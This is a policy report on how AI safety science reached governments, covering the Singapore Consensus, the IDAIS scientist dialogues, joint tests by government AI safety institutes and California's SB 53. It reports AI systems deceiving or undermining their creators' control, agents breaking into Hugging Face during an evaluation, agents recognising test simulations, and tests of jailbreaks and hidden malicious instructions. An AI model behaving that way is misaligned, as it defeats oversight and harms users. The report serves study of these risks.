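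Joint projects present the same difficulty. Singapore and Korea have jointly tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data. Singapore AISI's web page *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* summarizes that work but does not present it as a result of the Consensus. In her speech, Teo also announced a scheme to accredit independent AI testers. The Consensus calls for more outside testing, but she presented the scheme as a way to reassure businesses that want to use AI.

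The Consensus matches government policy most closely on incident reporting. Song and colleagues proposed in 2025 that companies and countries share information about serious AI incidents as aircraft manufacturers do about accidents, and the 2026 paper repeated the call for shared reporting. At an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for sharing this information. He used the same comparison with aviation, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to share, then test ways of exchanging it securely, and later consider a wider framework. He wanted to include near misses, which existing reporting rules may not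 cover.

Wong could plausibly have taken the idea from the Consensus, since his government convened both meetings. That would be the third level of uptake, the adoption of wording or structure. But AsiaOne does not report that he credited the Consensus, and people often compare AI safety with aviation safety. A wave of incidents involving AI agents that summer had also given governments a more pressing reason to want a reporting system.

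Other Singaporean ministers made similar arguments, apparently without citing the Consensus. According to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026), Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told a forum on ties with China in September that countries could regulate AI differently and still agree on evaluation, safeguards and incident reporting. Three days later the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, used the same reasoning as the Consensus when he told the UN General Assembly that scientific cooperation could begin even while governments disagreed about how to govern AI. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reported that he cited three existing initiatives as possible foundations, none of them the Consensus: the UN's scientific panel, its Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a commission run by its telecommunications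 agency.

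## The International Dialogues on AI Safety between Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are private meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on a joint statement. Singapore's government convened the scientists behind the Consensus, but no government convenes IDAIS or commissions or approves its statements. IDAIS is a form of track-two dialogue, in which experts from rival countries talk without speaking for their governments. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes such channels as a place for ideas that officials may be unable or unwilling to discuss in public. The series began before the Paris summit and continued after it.

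### Organisers and participants

Four computer scientists started the dialogues: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Yao is a Turing Award winner, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. They met in October 2023 and released their statement on the eve of the Bletchley summit, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped set up that meeting, then founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series. The forum was a project of the research non-profit FAR.AI until late 2024, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. IDAIS's own history, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, names hosts and partners but no donors.

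| Meeting | Hosts and partners | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (Berkeley), FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Register powerful models; spend a third of AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | FAR.AI (support) | Red lines that no AI system may cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Emergency plans, proof of safety before release, research on verification |
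| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Mandatory safety checks, verifiable red lines, systems designed to be safe |
| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The red lines agreed in Beijing are the dialogues' best-known result. Under them, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about any of this. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who took part, found "remarkable agreement" on them, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024).

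Nineteen people signed the first statement, four from Chinese institutions. Thirty-two signed in Shanghai, and nearly half of them worked in China. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, joined in Beijing, as did Fu Ying, a former vice-minister, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua. Several signatories, including Xue and Russell, also worked on the Singapore Consensus. Companies are less well represented. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, and people from Zhipu, ByteDance and the Chinese start-up Stepfun have each signed at least once. Nobody listed as working for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek signed any of the first four statements.

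The separation from government is also looser than the term "track two" suggests. IAPS's guide for organisers, *International AI safety dialogues*, concentrates on meetings where no participant officially represents their government. IDAIS formally meets that condition, but an executive of IMDA, a Singapore government agency, signed in Venice. Two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute that advises on policy and standards, signed in Shanghai.

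### What the scientists asked for in Shanghai

The Shanghai meeting ran from 22 to 25 July 2025, five months after Paris, and dealt mainly with AI systems that deceive people. The signatories asked governments to require developers to test advanced models before release, let outsiders attack them to find weaknesses, and monitor them before and after release. According to NetEase, a Chinese news portal, the testing should include third-party assessments. The signatories also asked states to agree on verifiable red lines for AI behaviour, with an international body to coordinate standards. They asked researchers to develop systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add safety afterwards.

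Bengio's team could not have made these recommendations in the International AI Safety Report, whose mandate rules them out. The Shanghai statement is also blunter about the evidence. Its signatories wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety and control efforts". The 2026 edition of the Report describes similar experiments with far more caveats.

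The Shanghai statement therefore makes a stronger demand than the Report, but it is weaker evidence. A scientist who opposes mandatory testing can help write a literature review but can hardly sign the statement, so agreement among its signatories is a poor guide to opinion in the field. The Report is more useful to a minister who wants to know how good the evidence is, while the statement is more useful to one who has accepted the evidence and wants to know what to do.

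Bengio took part in both the dialogues and the Report. The dialogues' signatory lists make the two easy to confuse because they identify him as chair of the Report, next to his signature on a list of policy demands, when they could have given his university.

### Loss of control before and after Paris

The Venice statement of September 2024 can be compared directly with the London statement of April 2026. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice, mentions loss of human control in its first paragraph, before malicious use. The signatories warned that either could lead to "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity" and that the science needed to control advanced AI systems did not yet exist. They expected AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence in "the coming decades", though many experts thought it imminent.

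Most of the Venice proposals address this danger. Developers would have to show their national authorities that a system would not cross the Beijing red lines, two of which concern self-replication and deception. For the most capable models they would submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists. Engineers in other hazardous industries already do this. States would fund ways to check one another's claims and, in the longer term, set up an international regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe.

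The London meeting focused on misuse. In the full text, published by Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, the signatories warn that groups or individuals with minimal resources will within a year gain some state-level abilities to carry out cyberattacks, and that biological misuse will soon follow. They mention loss of control once, in the last paragraph, among the "broader set of risks ahead". None of their listed priorities specifically targets it, although testing models before release would help with it too. The text no longer includes the phrase "red lines" or the proposal for a new international body. The signatories instead ask leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models and to share information about threats.

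The London signatories still called loss of control a future risk, as the Venice signatories had. In the Shanghai statement, issued between the two meetings, the scientists treated deception by AI as something already observed. Their agreed assessment of the risk therefore grew firmer after Paris, but by 2026 they gave it much less space, most likely because the danger from cyberattacks had become more pressing. They wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Rivals may also find it easier to agree on misuse by criminals and terrorists, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants such groups to have these tools.

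The language also began to soften before Paris. At Ditchley Park the scientists wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", and in Beijing they wrote of "catastrophic or even existential" risks. The Venice text does not contain the word "existential".

In other respects the London text is more demanding. Al-Sibai, a journalist at Futurism, had complained in *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment* that the Venice signatories were vague about what the risks were and how they would arise. The London signatories described both. They also wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would delay a model's release, set down in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Two months earlier, governments in New Delhi had kept to voluntary measures. Three months after the London meeting, AI agents broke into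 Hugging Face during an evaluation. No terrorist or criminal directed them, so the incident fits the single clause on loss of control better than the pages on misuse.

### Contact with officials and echoes in policy

The clearest evidence of access to officials comes from China. On the second day in Beijing, according to IDAIS, the scientists presented their red lines to senior officials and company heads, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm". They also presented the Shanghai statement to senior officials and executives. In Venice they met a group of policymakers, along with Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, who signed the statement. The organisers describe no comparable meeting with American officials. They do not name or quote the Chinese officials, so the organisers' account is the only evidence of the enthusiasm.

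Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Hinton also met a vice-minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Yao attended the meeting with Chen. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, says Hinton probably raised loss of control, but the official accounts do not record which risks he discussed.

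Participants claim influence on policy as well as access. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as "a critical and credible source of references" for their policies and regulations, but he named no policy. ITU similarly reports that statements such as those from Ditchley Park and Beijing "informed" later official negotiations, without naming one in that passage. These claims may be true, since officials often use ideas without crediting them, but the public record supports no uptake beyond a mention.

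The World AI Conference in Shanghai released a Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, the day after the scientists signed their statement. The plan proposed emergency response measures, shared platforms for safety testing and more safety research. Of the Chinese texts, it seems to echo the scientists most closely, but its drafters can hardly have used a statement that was one day old. They could have drawn on the Venice text, which had called for emergency planning, but there is no sign that they did.

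A closer match is the risk framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published at the same conference. It sets red lines and early warnings for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, which cover four of the five Beijing red lines. The laboratory had just co-hosted the dialogue, and two of its researchers had signed the dialogue's statement. But Western companies use many of the same categories, so the wording alone doesn't prove a connection. The laboratory is also a research institute, not a regulator.

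CAICT is closer to policy. On 26 July it led the release of updated voluntary safety commitments for Chinese AI companies, with new promises on frontier risks and international cooperation (Secrss, 2025). Two of its staff had signed the Shanghai statement by then, but the companies' promises are much weaker than what the two had asked for. The commitments are not legally binding, and Concordia AI noted that they leave "frontier risks" undefined. If the dialogues influence Chinese policy, they probably do so through people like these, who can take an argument back to their institute, and such influence is very hard to trace.

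At the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Premier Li Qiang talked about keeping AI under human control, and the organisers repeated the idea in the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026). The idea is too general to credit to any one source. On the Western side, the nearest parallel is ministers' promise in Seoul, two months after the Beijing dialogue, to define thresholds for unacceptable risk. But AI companies had already begun publishing such thresholds, and the Venice signatories described their scheme as building on company policies.

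### The case for talking without governments

Supporters often compare the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits Pugwash with helping to achieve the Partial Test Ban Treaty and several later agreements, and notes that it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Noema is not a neutral source, because its publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice meeting. Pugwash first met in 1957 and the test ban came in 1963, so it would be unfair to expect a treaty from IDAIS after three years. The comparison is less helpful for working out how to reach an agreement, because governments owned the nuclear weapons, while private companies build most advanced AI, and few of the leading ones have sent anyone to IDAIS to sign its statements.

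Another argument for the dialogues is that scientists can speak candidly in them. Outsiders can't check this because the discussions are private, but the published results are some evidence. Scientists from both countries agreed in Shanghai that AI systems were already undermining human efforts to control them, while the governments' declarations from Paris and New Delhi did not mention loss of control.

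The argument from continuity has better support. The scientists met twice after the Paris summit, in a period when the United States refused to sign the summit's statement and gave up its seat on the Report's advisory panel. They met three times between the official US–China talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and the new government dialogue announced in September 2026. Other track-two talks also continued. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) shows that former officials and experts from the two countries held their eighth round in Beijing in October 2025 and again agreed on a joint text.

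### Who signs, and how freely

The organisers choose whom to invite, and those who accept mostly share their concerns. Eight of the 32 signatories in Shanghai worked for one of the three host organisations. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, signed none of the first four statements. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that he also did not sign an open letter on AI containment that Hinton and Bengio signed in October 2026, and that he has attributed recent incidents to engineering failures. Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI have warned against apocalyptic language. One of them, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind, said in The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The signatories can fairly be defended as a link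 between two countries rather than a sample of scientists, but only if nobody presents their statements as the view of the whole field, which the word "consensus" in the titles encourages people to do.

The statements are also not binding. Dong (2025), writing at Tsinghua in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, saw "a profound paradox" behind the apparent agreement, with conference after conference identifying the same shared risks. Defenders usually reply that governments need detailed proposals before they can negotiate, but the dialogues have a mixed record of supplying them. Ministers could negotiate a legal compact on delayed releases, but the Ditchley Park request that companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety never came with a way to enforce it.

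The hardest question is how independently the Chinese participants can speak. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, list Fu Ying, Yao and Xue among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. A Chinese official has confirmed that its members founded it with government support. People in such positions are unlikely to sign a text that Beijing strongly opposes.

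Defenders can reply that Chinese scientists give the same warnings outside the dialogues. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) documents that Yi Zeng, who signed the first three statements, told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction and also signed a call to pause large AI experiments. Zheng Nanning, who has briefed the Politburo on AI and signed none of the first four statements, warned at the 2025 conference that self-improving AI could escape human control. These examples don't show that the scientists could contradict their government in public, and neither do the Ditchley Park, Venice and London texts, which criticise no country by name. But if the Chinese signatories sign only what their government will tolerate, Western officials can at least infer that Beijing tolerates public calls for mandatory outside testing of AI models.

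## The network of government AI safety institutes and its joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes connects government offices that test advanced AI models. Scientists sign IDAIS statements as individuals, but the network's members are public bodies. The institutes are less independent than Bengio's team, which writes the International AI Safety Report, but a government can hardly disown a test that its own staff ran. The institutes also produce new measurements, while the Report only reviews existing research.

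### Ten members and four tasks

Leaders at the Seoul summit agreed to create the network, and officials launched it in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which signed the Bletchley Declaration, and India, the host of the 2026 summit, are not members.

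The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) hoped, in its mission statement, to reach "a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations". The members planned to do research, test models together, agree on how to interpret the results, and share their tools with countries at every level of development. All four commitments include the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member promised to share any particular result.

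Jackson (2024) reports in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that the launch also came with more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content. But Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, was already asking whether doubts about the American institute's future would hamper the network.

### New names in London, Washington and San Diego

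The British institute, which supplied most of the Report's secretariat, was the first to change its name, becoming the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit.

The American institute followed on 3 June, when the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that it would become the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), it would focus more on the potential of commercial AI but continue to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. Lutnick also asked it to write guidelines on the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards.

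The network itself dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's 9 December press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to the network's "evolving priorities" and the need to keep pace with the technology. The UK became Network Coordinator, and all ten founding members remained.

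The United States has stayed active. Its representatives attended a directors' meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources recorded every member except Kenya as present. CAISI then hosted the San Diego meeting. The British institute still counted the United States as a member when the network met in Seoul in July 2026.

In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST said that CAISI takes part in the network to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The statement came out on 13 February 2026, ten days after the Report's second edition was published without an American nominee. NIST also credited CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, more than six months before CAISI had that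 name. The Trump administration evidently regarded the network as an American achievement worth claiming, even though the previous administration had set it up.

### The first joint test

The institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the network's first joint test in October and November 2024. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes it as a trial of how to test together, not an attempt to learn anything new about the model. The three teams used Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, which anyone can download, and met weekly to compare their work.

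The members used three public benchmarks. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the passage does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. MMMLU tests a model in fourteen languages. They knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy for the best models, but this did not matter for their purpose.

| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Instructions for SQuAD2.0 |
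|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Basic, with four examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams exchanged their code and the model's answers, read the transcripts together and found two causes.

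One was output parsing, the way a program finds the final answer in the model's text. A program set to accept only "42" might mark "42 apples" as wrong. The other was the token limit, which can cut off a response before the model reaches its final answer if it is set too low. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The model's apparent failures fell from about 101 to about 38 per 1,000 problems, so more than half of them came from Singapore's test setup.

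The British score remained 1.6 points below the American one, which is more than the margins of error the two teams reported. The British team had used different worked examples, which may explain the gap.

The differences on SQuAD2.0 were larger, and there was no bug to repair. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's answer that is correct, with recall, the share of the correct answer that the model gives:

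F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct answer is "Norman Conquest" and the model writes "Norman Conquest of England". Recall is perfect, but only two of the four words match, so precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Telling the model to answer in as few words as possible would raise its score without improving its reading. The American team spent extra time on its instructions and scored 9.4 points higher than the British team, which gave basic instructions and no examples.

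Both figures are valid. The American score is closer to the model's best performance, and the British one may be closer to what an ordinary user would get. The difference matters a great deal for a dangerous ability, because an institute that puts less effort into drawing the ability out will conclude in good faith that the model is safer. If the test had measured hacking skills and both countries had set a safety threshold at 80, the same model would have crossed it in the American test but not in the British one. The teams responded by reporting the range of scores across different instructions. They also discussed agreeing on a test's design before running it.

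Only the US institute ran the multilingual benchmark MMMLU. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, which have less training data. The institute had written its reasoning examples in English for every language, and the network's members concluded that native speakers should help next time.

### Ten languages, then AI agents

They followed this advice in the next exercise. Its first results are dated 11 and 12 February 2025 in Paris, where the AI Action Summit was ending. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as the exercise's leaders. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Every network member except the United States contributed.

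The teams translated over 6,000 prompts and tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). On average, human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues don't disclose which model was which, so the scores would be of little help to a ministry choosing between them.

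Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English, scoring up to 14 points below the best other language.

The institutes also checked whether an AI model can replace human reviewers. The AI judge disagreed with the reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. They disagreed most often when the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. For example, when a model being tested was asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test, the judge accepted its reply because it was factual and contained a warning, but a human reviewer rejected it for encouraging the test.

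National law also complicated the comparison. Canadian reviewers found that a prompt about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not work as a test in Canada because the copyright had expired there in 2016. Countries using the same prompt can therefore disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

The same nine members took part in the third exercise, again without the United States. It dealt with AI agents and was their largest so far. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) announced the results on 17 July 2025, during the Vancouver meeting, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later gave the details.

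Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages with 156 tasks in each. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless requests with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or website the agent had to read. A third kind was harmless but easy to carry out carelessly, such as posting a batch of tweets that includes a password. The agents used simulated tools. One agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%, far below the scores for conversation in the previous exercise.

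These figures measure more than danger. In some tasks, an agent failed if it committed fraud, refused a harmless request or could not work the tools. In English, agents were unable to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Lack of skill may also have raised some scores. When the user's request was harmless, both models did better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian reviewers suspected that the models were not capable enough to follow malicious instructions hidden in Farsi text, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. French reviewers concluded that a single pass rate for such different tasks is extremely hard to interpret.

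A few agents also seemed to notice that they were in a simulation, a problem the First Key Update had raised in October 2025. This happened at least seven times in the English tests. One agent complied with a request to invent an identity for an American Social Security application, then advised the user to treat "such simulations" responsibly.

The United Kingdom, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested the hacking skills of two openly available models on two benchmarks. In one comparison, the models solved 68% and 57% of the tasks in the easier benchmark, Intercode, but about 10% and 8% of those in the harder one, Cybench. The choice of benchmark affected the results more than anything else the testers varied, including the agents' instructions and tools. Testers' mistakes caused some failures. For example, the prompt for one Intercode task named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py",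 and this alone made four of ten attempts fail.

Seah and colleagues also contradict themselves on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. In their analysis, higher temperatures hurt Model E and hardly affected Model F. Their recommendations switch the two models, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the official summary, repeats the switched version. The advice to find the best setting for each model before a full test holds either way. But the institutes need to check their text as carefully as their code, because few officials will read past the summary.

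### Common methods, open questions about risk

After San Diego, the members published eight points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that testers should decide what they want to find out before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, report the uncertainty in their results and write conclusions that non-specialists can understand. Some points resemble lessons from the joint tests, such as deciding whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and accounting for different languages and cultures.

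The members did not settle whether a test needs a "risk model", a theory of how what it measures could lead to real-world harm. For a shared understanding of risk, this is the most important gap. Two institutes may agree that an AI model solves 40% of a set of hacking exercises. To judge the risk to a hospital, they also need to know who might attack it, which skills the attacker lacks and whether the AI model supplies them. Without a risk model, one government can call 40% alarming and another harmless, and improving the test will not resolve the disagreement.

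The network's first guidance document, completed in July 2026, does not close the gap. The network, which now uses the acronym NAAIMES, wrote it for independent organisations that test AI for businesses and governments (NAAIMES, 2026). According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, the guidance does not explain how to interpret results, and it does not cover tests of agents, of uplift (how much a model helps people do something harmful), or of a model's propensity to behave badly. The Report's second edition relied on uplift and propensity tests for its findings on biological weapons and loss of control. The guidance will help two institutes get the same score on a standard test, but it doesn't yet cover the evidence that matters most for these risks.

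The omissions may be temporary. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will next give particular attention to agents. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 had shown why this was needed. Several institutes have also published essays on open questions in AI measurement. Canada's essay supports openness about methods but recommends withholding sensitive material, such as test data on cyberattacks or biological weapons. France's advises testers to start with the decision a test is meant to inform and ask which result would change it.

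### Retreat, or the price of keeping Washington

Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece on the Harvard Kennedy School's website, saw the American renaming as a retreat from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". The network's documents support a similar reading of its change of name. Its members first aimed to understand risks together, but by December 2025 they described their purpose as measuring and evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI. The British press release does not contain the word "risk", and uses "safety" only in the network's old name. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, described the change as part of a wider trend.

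MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* took the opposite view of the American institute, arguing that its core mission would continue under the new name. The network's work gives some support for this reading too. The American institute took part in a test of school mathematics under its old name and a Democratic administration. The tests on fraud and hacking came later, after both the British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names. The United States withdrew from the Report's advisory panel but stayed in the network, hosted a meeting and sent experts to debate methods. An administration that disliked the word "safety" could defend such work at home as standards and measurement.

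No official has said publicly that the members changed the name to please Washington, and there is some evidence against it. American representatives came to Vancouver in July 2025 while the network still had its old name, six weeks after Lutnick announced the end of the US AI Safety Institute. The British also dropped "safety" from their institute's name before the Americans did. The network's new name may have made it easier for the United States to stay, but it was probably not a condition of staying.

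American influence on the content is easier to show. NIST wrote that the consensus from San Diego "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", and the British institute says the 2026 guidance builds mainly on a NIST document, AI 800-2. In the agent tests, which the United States did not join, the testers used CAISI's version of Cybench. This is uptake at the third level, the adoption of structure, but the network is adopting it from a government. There is less evidence of influence in the other direction. The members have improved their own tests from one exercise to the next, for example by using two AI judges instead of one, but in their announcements they do not credit the joint tests with any regulatory decision.

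American membership also has a drawback. The United States, the network's founding member, values it for countering "authoritarian influence," so the network is unlikely to admit China. Chinese and American scientists can compare their views of risk at IDAIS or in Singapore, but their governments have no common test results from this network.

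## Use of the documents in European, Californian and other policy

Uptake of the International AI Safety Report is easier to trace in laws and official guidance, whose drafters often give reasons and sources, than in summit declarations. In California, experts advising the governor openly used the Report in June 2025, and a state law followed three months later. Bengio helped write the European Union's rules for the most advanced models, but those rules do not mention the Report. The Singapore Consensus seems to have left no trace in either place.

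### Telling influence from coincidence

If a government requires AI companies to check whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, the Report may have influenced that rule, since it warns of this danger. But the officials may have read the same studies, or copied a check that companies were already running and that the Report had only described. The wording of the rule would fit any of these explanations.

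An odd phrase or a mistake that reappears in a policy document can show that its drafters copied an earlier text. Dates can rule out copying if the policy was written first. If the same person worked on both documents, influence is more likely, though this doesn't show which ideas that person carried across. Even an open citation can mislead, since drafters may decide first and look for support afterwards. A useful question about each requirement is therefore whether it would exist without the earlier document.

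### California's expert report

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI models. He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, what the state should do instead. The office of the Governor of California (2025) described their task as an "empirical, science-based" analysis of frontier models and their risks. The state commissioned the work, but the text represents only its authors' views.

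Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that they "build directly upon" the International AI Safety Report in describing the state of the technology. They adopted its definition of artificial general intelligence, its account of what models could and could not do, its estimate of how fast the computing power used in training grows, and its three categories of risk. They also adopted its distinction between harms with established evidence, such as scams, and harms with growing but unclear evidence, such as AI-enabled biological attacks. This is uptake at both the second and third levels, since they cited the findings as evidence and borrowed the structure.

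The official advisory group also quoted the passage on the evidence dilemma and, within five months of its publication, drew a policy conclusion from it. Bengio's mandate did not allow him to do this, and his team had left the dilemma for governments to resolve. The group argued that if policymakers lack evidence, the state should favour policies that produce some, such as public disclosure by AI companies, access for outside researchers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

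Bengio's team had reported that some experts expected society-wide harm from AI within a few years. The Californian version instead says that some experts believe such harm could arise "within the next few months". This is probably a slip, but it makes the threat sound far more immediate. If a later bill or speech also gives the timescale in months, its author most likely got it from the Californian version and not from the original.

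The first edition was almost five months old when the Californians published, so they also had to update the evidence themselves. They added newer results from company documents, such as Anthropic's reasons for putting stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Bommasani and colleagues noted that evidence on biological and similar weapons, and on loss of control, had grown since their March 2025 draft. Bengio's team covered much of the same evidence in the First Key Update, but only in October, after California had passed its law.

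Bengio also reviewed the March draft, as did Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser to the Report. They may have encouraged the authors to rely on the Report, but the draft's open citation already shows that the Report's ideas reached California.

### From the expert report to SB 53

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in February 2025. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), the new bill was mainly meant to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and some safety advocates were disappointed that it lacked the earlier bill's reporting and auditing requirements. The Senate passed it by 37 votes to 0.

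The bill was expanded after the experts reported. In a hearing transcript published by CalMatters, Wiener said he had "incorporated aspects" of their work. According to the Senate analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly's amendments of 5 September required large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the Senate accepted the amended version by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September and that it became law on 29 September. California was the first state to enact a statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

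The link between the Californian expert report and the law is unusually well documented. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) states that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". This is uptake at the fourth level, a decision that can be traced to a document, for the Californian report. The International AI Safety Report is one step further back in the chain.

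The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also quoted the International AI Safety Report directly, which is a clear case of the second level. Its analysis of the bill cited the report by name on the evidence dilemma. The committee first noted the objection that imposing safeguards too early "could stifle innovation", which it had to add itself because the quoted passage does not include it. It then quoted Bengio's team on the danger of waiting.

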